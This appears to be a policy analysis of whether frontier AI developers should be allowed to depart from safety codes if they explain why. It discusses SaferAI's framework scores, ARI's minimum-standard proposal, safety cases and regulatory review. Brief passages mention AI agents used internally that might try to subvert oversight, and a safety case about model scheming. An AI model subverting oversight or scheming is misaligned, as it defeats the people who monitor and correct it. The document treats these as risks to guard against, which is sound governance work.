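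| Astra | Critical capability possible, so security comes first; within a day, then 11 days later | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

The 2026 explanations are better than those from 2025, particularly on risk. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, and they became known because somebody objected or the developer chose to publish. The later cases also involved more dangerous models, so developers had more to explain.

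The developers did not admit to a departure in any of the six cases. Google denied breaking its promises, OpenAI argued that its rules did not apply or meant something else, and Anthropic changed its rules. In the Astra case, OpenAI did not discuss the rule. A duty to explain only the departures that developers admit would have required nothing in any of these cases. British companies also fail to disclose departures, but the FRC can compare their claims with a code whose meaning they do not control.

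### Grades for the frameworks themselves

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much developers have committed to, which individual cases cannot show. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

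| Developer | Governance | Treatment of risks | Identification of risks | Analysis and evaluation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
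| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because they are measured against a benchmark that SaferAI calls aspirational. They also measure whether a framework describes a practice, not how good the practice is, so a developer could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework and does not cover the 2026 rewrite.

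SaferAI also gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider". Vague commitments are hard to break, so if a developer with a low score reported few departures from its framework, that would be poor evidence of safety.

The study also compared successive versions of two frameworks and found changes that weakened them without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. After releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft framework's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, xAI also removed capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named the internal councils that oversaw it, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also had a threshold for AI research that gave a doubling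 of past rates of progress as its example, which version 3.0 replaced with one about "substantially accelerating" progress. SaferAI cautioned that such changes may affect only what a company publishes, not what it does. It contrasted them with version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, because Anthropic had explained that change at length.

### Comparing the frameworks with the EU Code

SaferAI's criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code of Practice, but SaferAI did not map them to the Code, so its scores don't measure compliance. Some of its findings still show how far the published frameworks were from what the Code now requires of signatories.

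The Code requires independent outside evaluation of a model except in two situations. No framework scored above 25% on giving outsiders a say in how the developer evaluates its models. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting outsiders repeat the evaluations, and both kept discretion over whether to allow this. The Code also requires a signatory to justify why a model's risks are acceptable, yet every framework scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

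The gap on revisions is partly a gap in what the public can see. A signatory that made changes like xAI's or Google DeepMind's would now have to record its reasons and give the new text to the EU's AI Office, but the public might never see either. A company may also do more under the Code than its public framework promises, so a fair comparison of its practice with the Code would need the reports it sends to the AI Office as well as the framework on its website.

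### What outsiders cannot check

Evidence on whether developers keep their commitments is weaker still. The Midas Project tracks changes and alleged violations on a public dashboard, and reports that developers consistently set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. But the dashboard can't show how often developers keep their commitments, because it would miss cases such as a developer delaying a release to finish a test without telling anyone. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments, but does not describe the cases.

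Public documents also can't show whether a stated reason was the real one. To check OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would need the results of its proxy tests for autonomy and the Safety Advisory Group's assessment of them. Drafts of the 2025 framework might show whether OpenAI had always intended the condition on autonomy or read the framework that way only when the safeguards were not ready. Some of these records should exist, because OpenAI committed in its framework to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning.

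## Which AI safety rules could allow departures, and on what terms

A comply-or-explain rule for frontier AI would need a safety code written by a body independent of the developers. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule under that name. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) uses the phrase "comply or explain", but for AI systems that help to run company boards. It offers a choice between a humanlike interface and more detailed on-screen explanations.

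The closest work, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is about how specific AI rules should be. It compares specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with broad principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. It recommends that governments start mainly with principles for frontier AI, have regulators and outside bodies watch closely how developers apply them, and add more rules as good practice emerges. A comply-or-explain provision falls between the two, because it is as specific as a rule but developers can depart from it. It would still need the close oversight that the paper recommends, which goes well beyond what British companies face.

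### The case for letting developers depart

The argument for comply-or-explain has four premises:

1. Good safety practice is unsettled and can change within months.
2. Developers know their own systems best.
3. A fixed rule can lock in a poor method.
4. Published reasons let other developers learn from a departure and let outsiders check it.

Testing is one example of unsettled practice. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that evaluating models for dangerous abilities was still more art than science. Testers may find an ability only after giving the model the right tools, prompts or extra training, and the best technique can differ between models. Codes change more slowly. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter suggested regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

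If practice is this unsettled, readers may have no standard for judging a departure, but experts can still agree on what developers should do without agreeing on how. Schuett and colleagues cite a survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, in which 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. The same share agreed that developers should have outsiders try to break powerful models before deployment. A code could therefore require testing without exception and let developers explain why they used a different method from the one it recommends.

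Developers have the best access to their models and employ many of the leading safety researchers. That helps them choose a test but does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and so decides for society which risks are tolerable.

Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, but they are unsure whether this favors principles or specific rules, because developers could abuse the freedom that principles give them or game the rules. They propose that developers devise the methods and regulators judge whether those methods are good enough, arguing that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. This is plausible for a regulator that has technical staff and can demand records,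 but not for the shareholders who judge British companies' explanations.

The history of nuclear power supports the worry about fixed rules. American regulators first imposed detailed requirements on power plants. These did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues caution that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, whereas AI regulators know less. Companies can also game specific rules, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner in official tests than on the road. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government's 2023 list of practices, warned that some of them might prove infeasible or undesirable.

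A regulator can set an objective and accept any method that achieves it, as the EU Code does for security. This avoids locking in a method without allowing departures from the rule. But nobody can yet reliably measure how much risk a set of safety tests removes, so a developer may have a good argument for a different test without being able to prove that it is equivalent. Comply-or-explain is most useful then.

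Published reasons could also help other developers. If a developer explained that a standard test gave misleading results on its newest model, others could stop relying on that test. But British companies' record suggests that many explanations would be vaguer. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that companies' annual reports were disclosing more about AI risks without a matching improvement in substance. It suggests possible reasons, including immature risk management and a fear that specific statements could create legal liability.

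That fear would probably be stronger for a departure, since the developer has to admit that it did not follow the code. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common, so even a voluntary framework could carry legal weight. Somebody harmed by a model might use the developer's explanation against the developer in court. To get candid explanations, regulators would have to make it riskier to hide a departure than to explain it, for example with heavy penalties for concealment.

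### Objections that are special to AI

Some harm from AI would be impossible to undo by the time anyone read a developer's explanation for departing from a rule. A British company that has kept the same chair too long can appoint a new one, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies. Requiring the explanation before release would help only if somebody had the time and power to stop the release.

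The danger can also begin before release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that when developers use AI agents internally to speed up their research, oversight must withstand the agents' attempts to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. If developers only had to explain departures at release, outsiders might not learn about a lapse in this oversight for months.

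The small number of developers creates a different problem. The UK Code applies to hundreds of companies, so a company with an unusual board stands out, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts about five frontier labs. If two of them shortened their outside evaluations, 40% of the industry would have departed from the code, and readers could no longer tell what was normal by looking at common practice. The five could also all adopt a weak practice and cite each other to justify it.

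A regulator could read everything five developers wrote, whereas the UK's Financial Reporting Council reads only a sample of companies' reports. A small team graded twelve frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The code's drafters would have to define good practice themselves, without relying on what most developers do.

Competition gives developers a strong reason to depart from a rule, because skipping a test can bring a release forward by weeks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) cites the framework's attention to competitors as support for the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom without outside regulation. Published departures could speed up such a race, because once one developer has explained why a shorter evaluation was enough, its competitors can copy both the evaluation and the explanation.

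Secrecy could be just as harmful, since developers that can't see what their competitors do may assume the worst. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that publishing the results of independent reviews could reduce the pressure to release untested models. A code could also limit the competitive gain from departing by requiring the developer to finish any skipped test soon after release, so that it gains time but saves little of the test's cost.

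Some honest explanations would be dangerous to publish. A developer might have stopped a test early because it was producing usable instructions for a weapon, or because the results exposed a weakness that attackers could exploit. Other explanations would reveal trade secrets. Developers therefore need some right to withhold information, but that right is easy to abuse.

Khan finds this problem in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. It would let developers redact their reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, grounds that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. The proposed annual audit would not help, because the auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, not whether its public report was complete. Khan recommends giving a regulator the unredacted reports and appointing someone to settle disputes over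 redactions.

### A legal minimum that no explanation can displace

The main alternative to comply-or-explain is a minimum standard that developers must meet, whatever reason they give for departing from it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a detailed proposal of this kind in August 2026. ARI's first condition for any federal framework is that developers must not set the safety standards alone.

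ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that addresses five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
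- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

A regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them periodically. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the standards. Accredited private firms could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate.

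ARI's proposal would require a developer whose safeguard is in dispute to halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. Crucially, comply-or-explain would let the developer carry on while readers judged its explanation. ARI's approach is clearly safer when the potential harm is irreversible.

A permanent minimum could still lock in a mistake. ARI wants each new set of standards to protect the public at least as well as the last, but would allow the technical requirements to loosen as safety science improved. That is sensible in principle, but a regulator would need a way to compare how well the old and new requirements protect the public. A developer that invented a better test might also have to keep running the old one until the standards were next updated.

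Enforcing the minimum would also take a lot of work. ARI expects that the government can maintain the expertise but probably can't keep up with continuous examinations as the number of developers and models grows. Comply-or-explain needs fewer examiners only if the regulator leaves some explanations unchecked.

ARI is right that developers' own frameworks are not enough as a minimum standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks published by five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A developer's explanation for departing from such a framework would reveal little about whether its model was safe.

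A law could set a minimum that developers must always meet and let them explain departures from more demanding provisions. The difficulty is deciding which requirements belong in the minimum.

### How to sort the requirements

A regulator should allow departures from a provision if the good ones are likely to bring more benefit than the bad ones do harm:

**share of good departures × gain from each > share of bad departures × chance of failing to stop one in time × harm from each**

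Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of departures from a prescribed testing method would improve on it by 10 units each. The other 60% would each do 20 units of harm unless stopped, and the regulator would fail to stop 30% of these in time. The expected benefit per departure is 4 units and the expected harm is 3.6, so the regulator should allow departures, but only by a narrow margin.

The result is very different for rules that protect models from theft. Suppose 5% of departures would be improvements worth 10 units each, and the rest would each do 100 units of irreversible harm. The expected benefit per departure is then 0.5 units and the expected harm is 95, so the regulator should not allow departures from these rules.

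Nobody knows the real numbers, but a regulator can estimate which side is larger by asking four questions:

- **Can anyone undo the harm?** If not, discovering a bad departure afterwards is too late.
- **How settled is the practice?** If experts agree on what works, few departures will improve on it.
- **Can outsiders check what the developer did?** If not, bad departures will stay hidden.
- **Who bears the harm?** If it falls on outsiders, the developer has more reason to depart when it shouldn't.

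Schuett and colleagues ask similar questions about settled practice and incentives when they consider how specific a rule should be. Reversibility deserves more weight in deciding whether a developer may set a requirement aside than in deciding how to write it.

A requirement should have no exceptions if it guards against harm that nobody can undo and that falls mostly on people outside the company. The developer may still choose its method if outsiders can confirm that the method achieves the same result. If somebody can stop or limit the harm and the practice is unsettled, the developer should be free to depart from the requirement and explain why, provided that outsiders can check the facts. If outsiders can't check them, the regulator should first rewrite the requirement so that they can.

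The table applies these questions to five requirements. The ratings are an original analysis and do not come from any of the works cited.

| Requirement | Can anyone undo the harm? | How settled is the practice? | Can outsiders check? | Who bears the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect an unreleased model from theft | No | Partly | Yes, with access to the developer's systems | Mostly the public | No exceptions, but equivalent methods allowed |
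| Report serious incidents to the regulator by a deadline | Often not, if the delay lets harm spread | Mostly | Yes, once the incident is known | Mostly the public | No exceptions |
| Hold back a model above a danger threshold until safeguards work | Often not | The need for safeguards is settled; the right threshold is not | Partly | Mostly the public | No exceptions |
| Give outside evaluators 20 working days before release | Partly: the developer can withdraw access to a model, but not published parameters | No | Yes | Mostly the public | Explanation allowed, unless the developer publishes the parameters |
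| Use a named method to draw out a model's abilities | Usually, if another test follows soon | No | Yes, if they can repeat the test | Mostly the public | Explanation allowed |

This largely agrees with Schuett and colleagues, who think rules on reporting can already be quite specific, rules on evaluation should stay abstract, and rules on security should fall in between. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also lists preventing theft and quickly disclosing potentially catastrophic risks to governments among the minimum practices it recommends.

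The rule on holding back a dangerous model is the hardest to classify as open or closed to departures, because the threshold that triggers it can be wrong. A developer should be able to challenge the threshold, but only before its model reaches it. After that, the developer might object just because the threshold is blocking a profitable release.

The duty to disclose departures must also have no exceptions. If a developer were allowed to explain why it had not disclosed its departures instead of disclosing them, readers would not know how many there were.

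### An eight-day evaluation

Imagine a safety code whose Provision 7 asks developers to give outside evaluators 20 working days with each new model before release. A developer allows only eight for its latest model, Model B. It could publish a weak statement like this:

> Independent experts evaluated Model B before release. We gave them a period of access that we considered appropriate to the model's risks. We remain committed to the highest standards of safety.

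This does not name the provision, the number of days or the reason for the departure. Most readers would not even notice that the developer had departed from the code. A strong statement would be much more specific:

> We departed from Provision 7, which asks for 20 working days of outside evaluation before release. Our evaluator had eight, from 1 to 10 March, because we had retrained Model B in February to repair a safeguard and did not want to postpone our launch on 11 March. The evaluator finished its biology and cybersecurity tests but only three of its 12 tests of long autonomous tasks. When it evaluated Model A for 20 days last year, it found two of nine serious problems after the eighth day, so it may have missed problems in Model B. The evaluation will continue until 26 March. Until then, we are keeping long autonomous tasks switched off and limiting access to 300 business customers.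 We will withdraw the model within 24 hours if the evaluator finds a serious problem. Our safety committee approved this plan on 26 February by four votes to one. The evaluator has confirmed the facts in this statement but does not endorse our decision.

The strong statement gives readers facts they can use to challenge it. If Model B had nine serious problems and the evaluator found them at the same pace as before, the evaluator would have missed about two. Switching off long tasks would help if the missed problems involved such tasks, but not if Model B could help one of the 300 customers make a biological weapon. The evaluator had finished its biology tests, but readers would want to know whether either of the problems found late in Model A concerned biology.

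The developer's reason is weak because keeping its launch date did little for the public. A better reason would be that Model B was no more capable than Model A and had the same safeguards. The EU Code makes an exception to outside evaluation on similar grounds. A regulator could accept the better reason and reject the one about the launch date, even if both were stated just as candidly.

### A public summary and a full version for the regulator

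The developer could publish the strong statement as a summary and send the regulator a longer version. The public would still see the provision, the eight days, the reason, the restrictions and the end date. The regulator would also see the unfinished tests, any weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and the safety committee's minutes. If the minutes showed that the dissenting member had warned of a specific danger, the regulator could ask why the developer left it out of the summary.

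ARI proposes a similar division for developers' reports on automated AI research. Developers would file the reports confidentially every quarter and publish summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to the public. ARI would also protect developers from penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure. Under a similar rule, the regulator in the Model B case could act on the short evaluation but could not punish the developer for admitting it.

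The full version could include a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case has four parts: the objective, the argument, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

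If a safety case were required, the developer of Model B would have to show that the model was safe enough for 300 customers to use with long autonomous tasks switched off, rather than just explain why eight days of tests were enough. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues treat a model as an unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Eight days of tests could not show on their own that the probability was below that threshold, so the developer would have to state what else it was relying on.

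There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective. Critics argue that they can create false confidence because good ones are very difficult to write or review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that reviewers need the developer to state what decision the case supports, describe the system and where people will use it, and explain why its tests are relevant there. That explanation matters most where the developer tests simplified tasks instead of the real danger. For Model B, a reviewer would ask whether the three completed autonomy tests could represent the other nine.

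### Third-party review and an expiry date

An independent reviewer could check compliance by confirming that the evaluator had eight days and finished the tests the developer listed, and that the restrictions were in place. Judging whether eight days were adequate needs a different kind of expertise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that an accounting firm could work with a specialist evaluation firm. The specialist should not be the firm that evaluated Model B, because it would be reviewing its own work.

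Timing is a bigger problem. Even the most comprehensive approach in that paper includes a review only every 12 months, so Model B's departure, which lasts about two weeks, would end long before the reviewer arrived. The paper also describes reviews triggered by specific events, and a code could make every departure from an important provision a trigger.

A reviewer with access to sensitive files is also a security risk. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a flaw during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. A developer can reduce this risk by having reviewers read documents in a secure room, recording which files they open, and limiting each person's access to what they need.

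The reviewer must also be independent. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay for examinations through a fund run by the regulator, the share of a reviewer's revenue that could come from one developer would be limited, and reviewers would have to rotate. In the plan's final phase, the developer would choose one reviewer for each area of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a further review, so a lenient reviewer would be easier to spot.

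An expiry date would make the end of the departure legally binding. In the strong statement, the developer says the evaluation will finish on 26 March, but nothing happens if it doesn't. With an expiry rule, the developer would have to withdraw Model B that day unless the evaluator had finished. It could not keep renewing the departure by writing a new paragraph, as a British company did with its external board review. The rule would not work if the developer had published Model B's parameters, because people could keep running their copies.

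### When explanation becomes approval

The strongest addition would be to let the regulator reject the developer's reason, so that a well-written statement alone could no longer get the developer extra time. If the regulator decided that keeping a launch date was not a good enough reason, it could order the developer to withdraw Model B until the evaluation was complete.

But the regulator would have to act quickly. If it received the statement at the launch on 11 March and took ten working days to decide, its answer would come on 24 March. By then the model would have been on the market for most of the departure, and withdrawing it would shorten the departure by only two working days.

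ARI's proposed emergency power would be quicker, because an order to halt a deployment would take effect immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. A short evaluation alone would probably not provide that evidence, because nobody would yet know whether the evaluator had missed anything.

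The regulator could instead review the explanation before release. Whether this is still comply-or-explain depends on what happens if the regulator does not reply.

| Arrangement | If the regulator does not reply | Type of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer explains at release, and the regulator can reject the reason later | The model stays available | Comply-or-explain with enforcement |
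| The developer files its explanation five working days before release | The developer can release the model | Comply-or-explain with a right to object |
| The developer must wait for the regulator's consent | The developer cannot release the model | Approval |

Recent proposals differ on whether the government could block a release. According to Khan, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but the center could not block the model. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* also calls for a regulator with the power to block any release that cannot meet a defined standard.

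A comply-or-explain system can also become an approval system without a change in the law. If the regulator rejected most explanations, developers would start asking for its consent in advance, as the FRC feared British companies would. The same could happen if the regulator often objected on the last day of the notice period, since few developers would prepare a launch they might have to cancel.

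Even a short notice period makes departing less attractive. If the regulator had five working days to read the evaluator's results from 10 March, the developer could release Model B on 18 March at the earliest, compared with 29 March if it completed the full evaluation. Departing would save it seven working days, rather than the 12 it would save if it could release the model immediately. It would also have to write the explanation, pay for the review and risk a rejection, so it might decide to wait for the full evaluation.

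For a requirement that should have no exceptions, approval may be the only safe way to allow an unusual case. ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, so other developers can learn little from its decisions. A regulator that accepts or rejects a departure could instead publish a summary of its reasons alongside the developer's.
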